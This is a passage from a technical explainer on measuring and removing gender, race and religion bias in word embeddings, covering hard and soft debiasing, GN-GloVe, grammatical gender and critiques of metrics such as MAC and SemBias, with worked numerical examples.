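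Ethayarajh and colleagues' other criticism concerns very short word lists. With one target word on each side, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the cosines are. "Door" scored as more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". They call both results highly significant, with p-values of 0, but with only two target words a correctly computed p-value can't be lower than 0.5. The example is a good reason to distrust effect sizes from tiny lists, but it gives little evidence about tests with eight or more words per list.

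### What does training add?

To compare an embedding with its corpus, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA). It is the dot product of a word's vector w with a gender direction b of length 1:

RIPA = w·b

Unlike a cosine, it doesn't divide by the length of the word's vector. If b comes from a single pair of words x and y, and the embedding reproduces its PMI table perfectly, RIPA is proportional to

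log [ p(w | x) / p(w | y) ]

where p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x. This ratio can also be calculated directly from the corpus. Any difference between the two values must then come from the embedding's failure to reproduce the table exactly.

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and averaged the results over ten gender pairs. These are the average strengths of association, ignoring direction:

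| Words | In the corpus | In the embedding | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 random neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |
| 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 | +0.197 |
| 164 gender-appropriate words, such as "queen" | 0.231 | 0.522 | +0.291 |

Training made no detectable difference on average to the associations of the random words, which represent most of the vocabulary. It strengthened the associations of stereotyped words by nearly 80% and more than doubled those of gender-appropriate words.

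The size and direction of the change varied a lot between words. On a scale where negative numbers mean female, "nurse" went from −0.190 in the corpus to −1.047 in the embedding, while "doctor" became less gendered, going from −0.135 to −0.059. By direct co-occurrence, "doctor" was almost as female as "nurse", and the two were far apart only in the embedding. "Architect" changed from slightly female in the corpus to male in the embedding.

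Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to second-order similarity. "Nurse" shares many contexts with female words, and an embedding with only a few hundred numbers per word places such words closer together than their direct co-occurrence warrants. The same process gives "Toronto" and "Melbourne" similar vectors even if few sentences mention both.

The size of the amplification is less certain than its existence. The corpus figures depend on two constants that the researchers had to estimate, but a wrong constant would probably affect all three groups, so it can't easily explain why only two changed. The choice of stereotyped words is a bigger concern. They came from Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of analogies, which an algorithm had found in another word2vec embedding. Words picked because they are strongly gendered in one embedding are likely to be strongly gendered in another,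 so the 80% may be too high for stereotyped words in general.

Later systems don't just copy the frequencies in their training data either. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) studied models that translate speech. When one model used a feminine term in Spanish, the masculine form of that term was more common in the training data 88% of the time. So the model doesn't always pick the more frequent form, but this isn't evidence of amplification, because the training data used masculine forms much more often overall.

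Association through context also persists in current language models. In tests of nine models, *Guilt by Association* (2026) found that mentioning a stereotypically female concept in a scene raised the share of answers that a person was female from 14% to 35%. Across male and female concepts, merely mentioning the concept shifted answers 73% as much as directly involving the person with it.

Whether training adds the extra femaleness of "nurse" depends partly on what counts as being in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues' corpus figure includes only direct co-occurrence, but writers also use "nurse" and "she" in similar contexts, and an embedding that picks up this similarity is still reflecting the text. The stereotype itself is therefore mostly copied, while training changes how strongly it shows. Frequency effects, by contrast, appear even in shuffled text, so training creates them from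 unequal word counts alone.

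## Can a stereotype be removed from a finished embedding?

A stereotype can be only partly removed from a finished embedding. A program can edit the vectors so that "nurse" is exactly as close to "he" as to "she", and the edited vectors score about as well as the originals on standard tests. Researchers call this kind of editing debiasing. It doesn't require the corpus or any retraining, so anyone who downloads an embedding can do it. But the usual edits remove only what lies along a gender direction, and *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) argues that this mostly hides the bias, because stereotyped words still group together.

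### What should go and what should stay

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to make every gender-neutral word equally far from "he" and "she", and to remove the associations between neutral words that come from gender. They also wanted to keep the gender in words like "father" and the associations unrelated to gender, such as those among words for football.

Someone therefore has to decide which words are neutral. Gender-specific words are much rarer, so Bolukbasi and colleagues listed those and treated everything else as neutral. They picked out 218 gender-specific words from 26,377 by looking for dictionary definitions containing words like "female", "brother" or "wife". They then trained a classifier on these and applied it to the rest of the 3 million words and phrases in the Google News vectors, which brought the total number of gender-specific words to 6,449.

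The classifier's F-score, which combines how many of the gender-specific words it found with how many of its picks were correct, was only 0.63 out of 1. Its accuracy was above 99%, but a program that labels every word neutral would also score above 99%. A gender-specific word that the classifier misses loses part of its meaning, and a neutral word that it wrongly picks keeps its stereotype.

For some words, there is no right answer about whether to remove gender. "Nursing" is neutral as a profession but not when it means breastfeeding, and only some Jewish congregations have female rabbis. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) keeps the gender of names, pronouns and words closely linked to one gender, such as "beard" and "bikini", and debiases all other words, including "sky" and "table". Kaneko and Bollegala's *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019)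 distinguishes feminine, masculine, neutral and stereotypical words. Its method aims to remove gender only from the stereotypical words and leave the rest unchanged.

### Whether to debias at all

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues were sceptical of debiasing from the start. An embedding learns stereotypes and meanings from the same regularities in text, so they argue that removing an association also removes information about the world. Gender stereotypes about occupations would be harmful in a program that evaluates job applicants, but necessary in one that reads historical job advertisements to work out whether men or women did each job.

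Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also doubt that anyone can specify what to remove, because ideas of prejudice change over time and differ between cultures. Psychologists have found that people attach more stigma to mental illness than to physical illness. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues replicated this result in embeddings, but they ask whether it is a prejudice and who should decide whether to correct it. Even after an edit, prejudice can return through other words that correlate with gender or race. They call debiasing "fairness through blindness" and would prefer software that retains the associations but follows explicit rules about when to act on them, as people can. They admit that this is a long-term research programme and not an algorithm, and suggest choosing less prejudiced training text in the meantime.

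Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that software should at least not amplify society's biases, and that debiased embeddings might slightly reduce them. This responds to the related objection that embeddings merely reflect society, so people should debias society instead. They accept that the original vectors could contain useful statistics for some applications, but recommend erring on the side of neutrality.

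Both groups think that whether to debias an embedding depends on the application. Debiasing a copy leaves the original intact, so a historian and a recruiter can use different versions. The remaining disagreement is about which version should be the default. If debiasing works, a debiased default makes sense for software that ranks people, since many developers will never examine the vectors they download.

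### Hard debiasing, step by step

Hard debiasing has three steps. The first finds the bias subspace, the one or more directions that capture the difference between groups. The program takes several defining sets, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and subtracts each set's average vector from the words in it. Principal component analysis then finds the k directions that these differences have most in common. For gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues used a single direction, the gender direction g. In general, if the directions are b₁ to bₖ, the part of a word vector w that lies in the subspace is

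w_B = (w·b₁)b₁ + … + (w·bₖ)bₖ

The second step, neutralizing, removes this part from every neutral word and rescales what is left to length 1:

new w = (w − w_B) / |w − w_B|

The third step, equalizing, applies to sets of words that should differ only in gender, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Let μ be the average of the vectors in a set, μ_B the part of that average in the subspace, and ν = μ − μ_B the rest. Each word e in the set then becomes

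new e = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) × (e_B − μ_B) / |e_B − μ_B|

All the words in the set now have the average, ν, as their component outside the subspace. The two words of a pair move to opposite sides of zero within the subspace, far enough from zero to give each vector a length of 1.

To illustrate the steps, suppose an embedding has three coordinates and its gender direction is (1, 0, 0). A word's first coordinate is then its gender component.

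| | Original | After neutralizing | After equalizing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| she | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.866, 0.3, 0.4) |
| he | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (−0.866, 0.3, 0.4) |
| cosine of nurse and she | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| cosine of nurse and he | −0.36 | 0 | 0.3 |

Neutralizing sets the first coordinate of "nurse" to zero, which leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and rescales the result to (0, 1, 0). "Nurse" is still closer to "she" because both have a large second coordinate. That similarity lies outside the gender direction, so neutralizing can't remove it.

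To equalize the pair, the program averages "she" and "he", which gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.4). Removing the gender component leaves (0, 0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5. To give each new vector a length of 1, the program sets its gender component to √(1 − 0.25) = 0.866 for "she" and −0.866 for "he". "Nurse" now has a cosine of 0.3 with both.

In the Google News vectors, for example, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", partly for reasons outside the gender direction. After equalizing, it is equally close to both but can still be closer to them than to "gal" and "guy".

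The formula subtracts μ_B because the gender components of the two words in a pair don't always lie on opposite sides of zero. In the Google News vectors, "male" lies slightly on the female side, so if the program only scaled the gender components of "male" and "female" to the required length, both words would end up with the same vector.

After hard debiasing, every neutralized word is exactly as close to one word of an equalized pair as to the other, because the pair differs only inside the subspace, where a neutralized word has no component. DirectBias, the average lean of neutral words along g, therefore falls to zero by construction. A score of zero shows that the program ran correctly, but it is not evidence that the stereotype is gone.

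### Soft debiasing

Equalizing also removes differences unrelated to stereotypes. To "grandfather" a regulation means to exempt existing cases from it, but "grandmother" has no such meaning. A program that predicts text should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation", but equalizing removes the information it would need to do so.

Soft debiasing is a compromise. It applies one linear transformation T to the whole vocabulary, chosen to make this sum as small as possible:

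‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

Here W contains all the word vectors, N the vectors of the neutral words and B the directions of the bias subspace. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The first term measures how much the dot products between words change, and the second measures how much of the neutral words' vectors still lies along the bias subspace. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used 0.2.

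In the invented example, suppose T halves the first coordinate of every word. After rescaling, "nurse" has a cosine of 0.97 with "she" and −0.12 with "he". The gap between the two cosines shrinks from 1.32 to 1.10, and "she" and "he" keep their other differences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues write that a large λ makes soft debiasing equivalent to neutralizing and equalizing, but the two methods treat gendered words differently. With a large λ, soft debiasing removes the gender component from neutral words. It also removes it from "queen" and "king", because it applies the same transformation to every word, and flattening the gender direction for thousands of varied neutral words flattens it for these words too. Hard debiasing keeps their gender because it treats gendered and neutral words separately.

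### Results on the Google News vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their search for pairs of words that differ in the way "she" and "he" do, and again asked crowd workers to judge the top 150. Before debiasing, at least half the workers saw a stereotype in 19% of the pairs. After hard debiasing, this fell to 6%, while the number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes.

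The method guarantees part of this improvement. Once the program has equalized "she" and "he", they differ only along g. Two neutralized words don't differ along g, so a pair like "sewing–carpentry" scores zero in the search if both words are on the neutral list. Any pair with a positive score must contain at least one word that kept its gender component. The drop to 6% is therefore decent evidence that the word lists were sensible, but little evidence about stereotypes outside the gender direction.

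Hard debiasing also changed the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" from "nurse" to "physician". Nissim and colleagues showed that the standard code can't return "doctor", so "physician" is about the best answer it could return.

The evidence on indirect bias is a single example. Among the five occupations nearest the softball end of the line from "football" to "softball", hard debiasing replaced "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress" with "infielder", "major leaguer" and "investigator". The new list is clearly better, although it still includes "bookkeeper", which has no obvious connection with softball. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that nobody knows how much of such a similarity comes from gender, so they couldn't measure the improvement properly.

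They also checked whether the vectors were still useful. The first two columns show scores on tests of whether related words have similar vectors, and the third shows scores on a standard set of analogies.

| Vectors | Similarity test RG | Similarity test WS | Analogies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62.3 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Hard debiasing | 62.4 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| Soft debiasing | 62.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

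Caliskan-Islam and colleagues predicted that debiasing would "necessarily hurt meaning and accuracy". These scores show almost no general damage, which is unsurprising when the edit removes only one of 300 directions. But the tests don't cover who does which job, so they can't detect the loss of that information, which is what the objection is about.

### Extending the method to race and religion

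In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019), Manzini, Lim and colleagues extended debiasing to more than two groups. They trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences from US Reddit users. Their defining sets included "black, caucasian, asian" and "africa, europe, asia" for race, and "judaism, christianity, islam" and "synagogue, church, mosque" for religion. As before, they subtracted the average of each set from its word vectors and looked for the directions the differences had in common.

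Three groups need at least two directions. With only one, equalizing would place each word at one of two points, so two of the three groups would end up with the same vector. Manzini and colleagues suggest choosing the number of directions by how much of the variation each one explains. They also acknowledge that the size of a word's racial component doesn't show which group the word leans towards, whereas with gender the two ends of the line stand for the two groups. The choice of words is another difficulty, because "africa", "europe" and "asia" differ in geography as well as race, so the subspace will include some of both.

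The analogies in the paper are weak evidence of bias. The one in the title was accidentally reversed, and the final version gives six others instead, such as "black is to homeless as caucasian is to servicemen". Nissim and colleagues reran all six on the same Reddit vectors, and four of the reported answers weren't among the top ten. "Servicemen" ranked about 212th on average, and the top answer was "homeless" when the program could repeat a word from the question. Another query started from "jew is to greedy", so it already contained the stereotype.

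Manzini and colleagues didn't use the analogies to judge whether debiasing worked. For that they introduced a score called mean average cosine similarity (MAC). Despite its name, it averages cosine distances, meaning 1 minus the cosine, between words for the groups and words for stereotypes:

MAC = average of (1 − cos(t, a)) over group words t and stereotype words a

The score is an average taken first within each list of stereotype words, then across the lists. A score of 1 means the average similarity is zero, and Manzini and colleagues treated any move towards 1 as a reduction in bias.

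| | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All six changes were statistically significant. For race, the average similarity fell from 0.108 to 0.075 with hard debiasing and to 0.015 with soft debiasing. Soft debiasing also did better on gender, although Bolukbasi and colleagues' crowd workers had found it less effective. The two studies used different vectors, and MAC probably also measures something different from what the crowd workers judged.

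Manzini and colleagues tested whether the debiased vectors were still useful for three tasks: recognizing names, labelling parts of speech and dividing sentences into phrases. Debiasing slightly improved name recognition and phrase division and usually slightly worsened part-of-speech labelling, by up to about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They warn that many of these changes may not be statistically meaningful. Some of the reported gains would also push the score above 1 (0.9971 plus 0.0103, for example), so the figures can't all be simple differences. The results suggest that debiasing did no great harm to performance on these tasks, but they don't suggest that it helped.

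### What a small change in the score can show

MAC has no natural zero point for bias. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) points out that a score of 0.859 for religion means an average similarity of only about 0.14, and that Manzini and colleagues had no control words to show whether this was unusual. The paper adds neutral words such as "hamburger" and "puzzle", and finds that 44% of their similarities to the religious words were further from zero than 0.14. This comparison is a little unfair, because single similarities vary more than an average does, but it shows why a score below 1 isn't enough to establish a bias.

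MAC also doesn't account for which stereotype belongs to which group. The distance from "quran" to "greedy", a stereotype about Jews, counts as much as the distance from "jew" to "greedy". Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak separated the two cases with a statistical model that estimates an average distance for each group word and each kind of attribute. For race and religion, words from a group's own stereotype weren't systematically closer to the group word than words from stereotypes about other groups. In the Reddit vectors, both kinds were closer to the racial words than the control words were. The original MAC score for race may therefore reflect specific stereotypes less than it reflects a general closeness between words for races and words for people and jobs.

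In the debiased Reddit vectors, stereotypically male and female words had moved together, but "hers" was the only gendered word whose relative distances changed substantially. For religion, average distances moved towards those of the neutral words, but the pattern for "muslim" didn't change. For race, the averages for matching and non-matching stereotypes became similar mostly because of large changes for "asian" and "asia". An average can therefore improve while most of the groups it covers keep their old associations.

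The p-values don't resolve this, because a transformation that pushed all words apart would also make distances grow more consistently than chance would predict. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue more broadly that significance tests on averages create false confidence. Their main evidence is a simulation of WEAT with random numbers, in which they report that about 38% of samples had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27. The 38% seems to be wrong. With 16 words, as in their set-up, an effect size of 1.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64 between a word's group and its score, and a correlation at least that strong would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Their argument for control words is much stronger and doesn't depend on the simulation.

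So a rise from 0.892 to 0.925 means that words for racial groups moved slightly away from a list of stereotype words. It doesn't show whether "criminal" moved away from "black", or whether it is now equally far from "black" and "caucasian". *From Prejudice to Parity* (2024) still used the score as its primary measure of success in debiasing the word embeddings of large language models.

### Languages with grammatical gender

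Standard hard debiasing would treat grammatical gender as bias in Spanish or French. In Spanish, "enfermera" (female nurse) leans female and "enfermero" (male nurse) leans male, as they should. "Agua" (water) has no female meaning, but it also leans somewhat female because of the feminine adjectives used around it.

Grammatical gender can easily outweigh the stereotypes. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) found that in Spanish and German, the association of men with careers and women with family disappeared when the comparison used only masculine nouns. In Spanish, grammatical gender had an effect size of 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. Training on text with every word in its dictionary form greatly reduced this effect, but it also removes grammatical information that a translation system, for example, might need.

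Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, preserved grammatical gender and used two directions, one for whether a word refers to women or men and one for its grammatical gender. They found the first by applying principal component analysis to pairs such as "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man), as is done in English. Most nouns, like "agua" (water), have no counterpart in the other gender, so for the second they used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two labelled groups, on about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. The second direction predicted a noun's grammatical gender correctly 92% of the time in Spanish and 83% in French.

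The two directions had a cosine of 0.389, so they overlapped but were far from identical. Some overlap is inevitable, because "mujer" is feminine in both senses. Zhou and colleagues removed the grammatical part from the first direction:

d_s = d − (d·d_g) d_g

Here d is the direction from the word pairs, d_g is the grammatical direction, and d_s is what remains, called semantic gender. Most nouns for objects lay near zero on d_s. The masculine and feminine forms of an occupation lay on opposite sides of zero, with the feminine forms further out. Vectors that place Spanish and English words in one space showed a similar imbalance, with "lawyer" closer to "abogado" (male lawyer) than to "abogada" (female lawyer).

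Zhou and colleagues counted that imbalance as bias. For nouns like "agua", they removed the component along d_s. For pairs like "enfermero" and "enfermera", they shifted both words along d_s until they were equally far from a central point, which could be zero or, in the shared space, the English word "nurse". With zero as the central point, for example, a masculine form at −0.1 and a feminine form at 0.3 would both move by −0.1, to −0.2 and 0.2. They also tried applying hard debiasing to the English vectors first, then aligning the Spanish vectors with them and shifting the pairs.

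The imbalance, measured with a version of WEAT on 58 Spanish and 23 French occupations, fell from 3.69 to 0.31 in Spanish and from 2.34 to 0.24 in French, while scores on a word-similarity test hardly changed. The shift makes each pair symmetrical along d_s by design, so a large drop on this measure was to be expected.

A translation test is more informative. Given "good", "doctor" and the feminine "buena", the correct answer is "doctora". Given the masculine "bueno" instead, it is the Spanish "doctor". Zhou and colleagues scored each answer as 1 if the correct word ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on. Before debiasing, the Spanish scores averaged 0.69 for masculine forms and 0.21 for feminine ones. With the combined method, they averaged 0.64 and 0.35. The gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.29, so about 60% of it remained.

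Contextual embeddings have the same problem, and researchers have only recently begun to separate grammatical gender from social gender in them. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, studied four BERT-style models using about 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns for objects. Because a contextual model computes a new vector for a noun in each sentence, they compared short, neutral templates with natural sentences from Wikipedia, where the surrounding words could add social associations to the grammatical ones.

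They then removed the estimated grammatical direction and measured what share of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for objects disappeared, and what share of the gap between paired occupation words, such as "actor" and "actriz", remained. Both shares should be high for a good grammatical direction.

| How they found the direction | Noun gap removed | Occupation gap kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
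| Difference between the two averages | 93% | 82% |
| Support vector machine | 77% | 80% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 44% | 87% |

Subtracting the average feminine noun from the average masculine one, or the reverse, gave the best balance. Linear discriminant analysis, which Zhou and colleagues had used on static vectors, removed less than half of the noun gap.

Xiao and Li's results are more mixed than their conclusion that templates work better than natural sentences. Templates removed slightly more of the noun gap in all six combinations of language and model, but natural sentences did better in three of the six on the score that combines both goals. The choice of sentences therefore seems to matter less than the choice of technique.

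The method removes grammatical gender so that researchers can measure or edit what is left, but it doesn't remove any stereotypes itself. The occupation gap it preserves includes stereotypes as well as the legitimate difference between an actor and an actress. Spanish and French are also closely related and have two genders each. German has three, and it isn't yet known whether a single grammatical gender direction would be enough for it.

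## How is a gender-neutral embedding trained from the start?

Researchers have tried two ways to train a gender-neutral embedding from the start. One changes the training objective so that gender information is concentrated in a reserved part of each vector. The other edits the corpus so that women and men appear in similar contexts. Both methods need a list of gendered words. They reduce some measures of bias with little loss of quality, but stereotypes remain in the vectors.

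The best-known example of the first approach is GN-GloVe (Gender-Neutral GloVe), which Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*. They objected that hard debiasing relies on a classifier to decide which words are neutral, so the classifier's mistakes end up in the vectors, and that it discards information about gender that fields such as medicine may need.

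### How GN-GloVe divides a vector

GN-GloVe splits each word's vector w into a neutral part n and a part r reserved for gender. Zhao and colleagues made r a single coordinate, so in an embedding with 300 numbers per word, n has 299. Anyone who wants vectors without gender can delete r.

Before training, they sorted the vocabulary into male-definition words such as "waiter", female-definition words such as "waitress", and gender-neutral words. The program then adjusts the vectors to make this total as small as possible:

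J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is the ordinary GloVe objective, which fits the vectors to the co-occurrence counts:

J_G = Σ f(X_ij) (w_i·c_j + b_i + b′_j − log X_ij)², summed over all pairs of words i and j

Here X_ij is how often word j occurs near word i, and c_j is the vector for word j as a neighbour. b_i and b′_j are adjustable constants for each word, and f limits the influence of very common pairs.

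J_D pushes the reserved coordinates of male and female words apart. Zhao and colleagues tried two versions. The one they used for most experiments is

J_D = −|Σ r over male words − Σ r over female words|

The minus sign means that a wider gap lowers the total. Nothing in this formula stops the gap from growing forever, so the program also has to keep every coordinate between −1 and 1. The other version gives each word a target, 1 for male words and −1 for female words, and penalizes the squared distance from it:

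J_D = Σ (1 − r)² over male words + Σ (−1 − r)² over female words

J_E keeps the neutral part of neutral words off the gender direction v:

J_E = Σ (v·n)², summed over the gender-neutral words

The program finds v by taking pairs such as "waiter" and "waitress", subtracting the female word's neutral part from the male word's, and averaging the differences. The neutral parts change during training, so the program recalculates v at the start of each epoch (one pass through the data). It keeps v fixed within the epoch to save computation.

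### A worked step

Suppose two male words have reserved coordinates of 0.9 and 0.7, and two female words have −0.8 and −0.6. The male coordinates add up to 1.6 and the female ones to −1.4, so the gap is 3.0 and J_D is −3.0. With fixed targets, J_D would be 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.30, and its minimum would be 0, reached when all four words hit their targets.

Suppose the neutral part has two coordinates, the gender direction v is (0.5, 0), and the neutral part of "doctor" is (0.4, 0.2). The dot product is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so "doctor" adds 0.2² = 0.04 to J_E. To reduce this penalty, the program lowers the first coordinate of "doctor" and leaves the second unchanged. With a step size of 0.1, the first coordinate falls from 0.4 to 0.384.

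J_G has the opposite effect. If "doctor" occurs more often near "he" than near "she" in the corpus, its vector has to reflect that difference to fit the counts. The penalty discourages this in the neutral part but doesn't apply to the reserved coordinate, so the stereotype can move there. Zhao and colleagues' plot of the reserved coordinate shows this, with "doctor" and "housekeeper" leaning towards different genders. The full GN-GloVe vectors therefore still contain occupational stereotypes by design, and a developer who wants to remove them has to delete the coordinate.

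But deleting it doesn't remove all gender from the gendered words. J_E applies only to neutral words, so the neutral parts of "mother" and "father" can still differ. If they grow more alike during training, v gets shorter and the penalty on neutral words weakens. Halving v in the example would cut the penalty for "doctor" from 0.04 to 0.01 without any change to "doctor".

### How much bias did it remove?

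Zhao and colleagues trained GloVe and GN-GloVe on the 2017 English Wikipedia and made a third set of vectors by hard debiasing the GloVe ones. They then measured how far occupation words lay along the line from "he" to "she", ignoring direction. The average was 0.080 for GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe (35% lower) and 0.019 for hard debiasing (76% lower).

"Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings" argues that GN-GloVe is nevertheless better at telling gender apart from stereotypes, and introduces a test called SemBias to show it. Each question offers four pairs of words. One pair differs in gender by definition ("waiter–waitress"), one is stereotyped ("doctor–nurse") and two are unrelated to gender ("dog–cat" and "cup–lid"). The embedding's answer is the pair whose vector difference is most similar to the difference between "he" and "she". Combining 22 definitional pairs with 20 stereotyped ones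 gives 440 questions.

GN-GloVe chose the definitional pair 97.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for GloVe and 84.1% for hard debiasing. But 20 of the 22 definitional pairs were also seed words in training, so J_D had already pushed the two words in each of them apart. On the 40 questions that used the other two pairs, GN-GloVe scored only 75%. The published percentages imply the following split:

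| Vectors | Seed pairs (400 questions) | Other pairs (40 questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 82.5% | 57.5% |
| Hard debiasing | 90% | 25% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 75% |

All ten of GN-GloVe's errors were on the 40 questions that used the two gendered word pairs left out of its training. It still answered 30 of them correctly, compared with GloVe's 23, so the training seems to carry over to other gendered words. But two pairs are very few to generalize from, and the improvement came mostly from choosing fewer unrelated pairs. GN-GloVe chose the stereotyped pair six times, only slightly less often than GloVe, which chose it eight times.

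Hard debiasing did no better than chance on these questions. Random guessing would pick the definitional pair 25% of the time, the stereotyped pair 25% and an unrelated pair 50%, and the actual figures were 25%, 27.5% and 47.5%. The likely explanation is that hard debiasing had treated some of these gendered words as neutral and removed their gender, which is the kind of mistake Zhao and colleagues set out to avoid. (Kaneko and Bollegala's later paper swaps the last two figures, which makes hard debiasing look much more stereotyped than it was.)

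Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, offer a less favorable explanation of GN-GloVe's high score. For each SemBias word, they compared its similarities to the other words before and after debiasing. The gender-definition words changed the most, although ideally they would change the least and stereotyped words the most. The words' positions along the line between "he" and "she" showed that GN-GloVe had mainly amplified the gender in words like "waitress" and removed little from words like "nurse".

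That fits the method, because J_D rewards a wide gap between male and female words. It also means SemBias is a poor test of debiasing. An embedding can get a perfect score by exaggerating the difference between "waiter" and "waitress" until it outweighs the one between "doctor" and "nurse", even if the stereotype is as strong as before.

WEAT results support the less favorable view. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran three WEAT tests on the vectors released by Zhao and colleagues, using first names to represent women and men.

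| Vectors | Career / family | Mathematics / arts | Science / arts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 1.81 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| GN-GloVe | 1.82 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| GN-GloVe without the reserved coordinate | 1.76 | 1.43 | 1.02 |
| Hard debiasing | 1.55 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

GN-GloVe didn't reduce any of the three effects, and the association between men and mathematics was significant in GN-GloVe but not in GloVe. Deleting the reserved coordinate barely helped. This may be because names carry gender too, and the training moves a name's gender into the reserved coordinate only if the name is on the seed list. *Lipstick on a Pig* also found that stereotyped words still group by gender in GN-GloVe.

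### Quality and coreference

GN-GloVe is about as good as GloVe for general purposes. Accuracy on the standard analogy questions fell from 70.8% to 68.9%, and on a second set of analogies from 45.8% to 43.7%. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity rose on five of six benchmarks with the main version of J_D, and on all six with the fixed targets. The gender terms may not have caused this rise, because Zhao and colleagues also limited the size of the coordinates in GN-GloVe, which alone could have changed the scores.

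The similarity benchmarks also contain stereotypes. Kaneko and Bollegala point out that in one, people rated "sexy" as more similar to "lady" and "girl" than to "man" and "guy". To balance the benchmarks, they added the missing opposite-gender word pairs with the same ratings, such as "baby" and "father" to match "baby" and "mother". GN-GloVe still scored higher than GloVe on five of the six balanced benchmarks.

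Zhao and colleagues also tested the vectors in a system for coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing. They used the WinoBias test, which has some sentences where a pronoun matches the stereotype for an occupation and others where it doesn't. With GloVe, the system scored 76.2 on the first kind and 46.0 on the second, a gap of 30.2 points. With GN-GloVe, the scores were 72.4 and 51.9, a gap of 20.5 points. The system's performance on ordinary text hardly changed.

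Wang and colleagues repeated the test two years later with the same type of system, and added a second set of sentences on which all the systems do better:

| Vectors | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 | Gap on the easier sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 30.2 | 29.0 | 15.2 |
| GN-GloVe | 20.5 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| GN-GloVe without the reserved coordinate | 16.1 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| Hard debiasing | 15.7 | 19.7 | 2.3 |

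In the original paper, hard debiasing narrowed the gap slightly more than GN-GloVe did, even after Zhao and colleagues deleted the reserved coordinate. In the rerun, GN-GloVe did clearly better than hard debiasing on the same kind of sentence but worse on the easier ones. GN-GloVe's result differed by 8.5 points between the two papers, more than any difference between the methods in the 2018 column. Both papers give a single figure for each set of vectors, so they don't show how much the gap varies between training runs.

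Both methods substantially reduce the gap in this application, by between a third and two-thirds on the harder sentences, but these numbers aren't enough to tell which method is better. Deleting the reserved coordinate helps a little in each of the experiments.

### Does GN-GloVe avoid sorting words in advance?

Zhao and colleagues describe sorting GN-GloVe's vocabulary into male, female and neutral words using definitions in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and no part of the training objective moves a word from one group to another. This doesn't support their claim that the method identifies gender-neutral words while it learns the vectors, so that it needs no separate classifier and can't inherit one's errors. Their published code comes with the seed words as ready-made lists, and they say that the method works in any language "as long as a list of gender definitional words is provided".

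GN-GloVe still sorts words into gendered and neutral, using a dictionary instead of the trained classifier behind hard debiasing. A dictionary may well make fewer mistakes than the classifier, but it can miss slang, new words and names. According to Kaneko and Bollegala, GN-GloVe's lists contain 223 male and 223 female words, out of a vocabulary of 322,636.

Mistakes in the word lists probably do less damage in GN-GloVe than in hard debiasing. If a gendered word is missing from the lists, GN-GloVe penalizes gender only in the neutral part of the word's vector, and the reserved coordinate can still encode its gender. This may be why GN-GloVe did so much better on the two pairs outside its seed words.

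### Re-encoding finished vectors

Unlike hard debiasing, GN-GloVe requires training on the whole corpus again. Kaneko and Bollegala's gender-preserving method starts from finished vectors. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder turns each vector into a new one and a decoder is trained to recover the original from it.

They prepared four lists: the 223 feminine and 223 masculine words from GN-GloVe, 1,031 neutral words that two annotators picked from the 3,000 most common English words, and 166 stereotyped occupations. The training objective is a weighted sum of four terms:

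L = λ_f L_f + λ_m L_m + λ_g L_g + λ_r L_r

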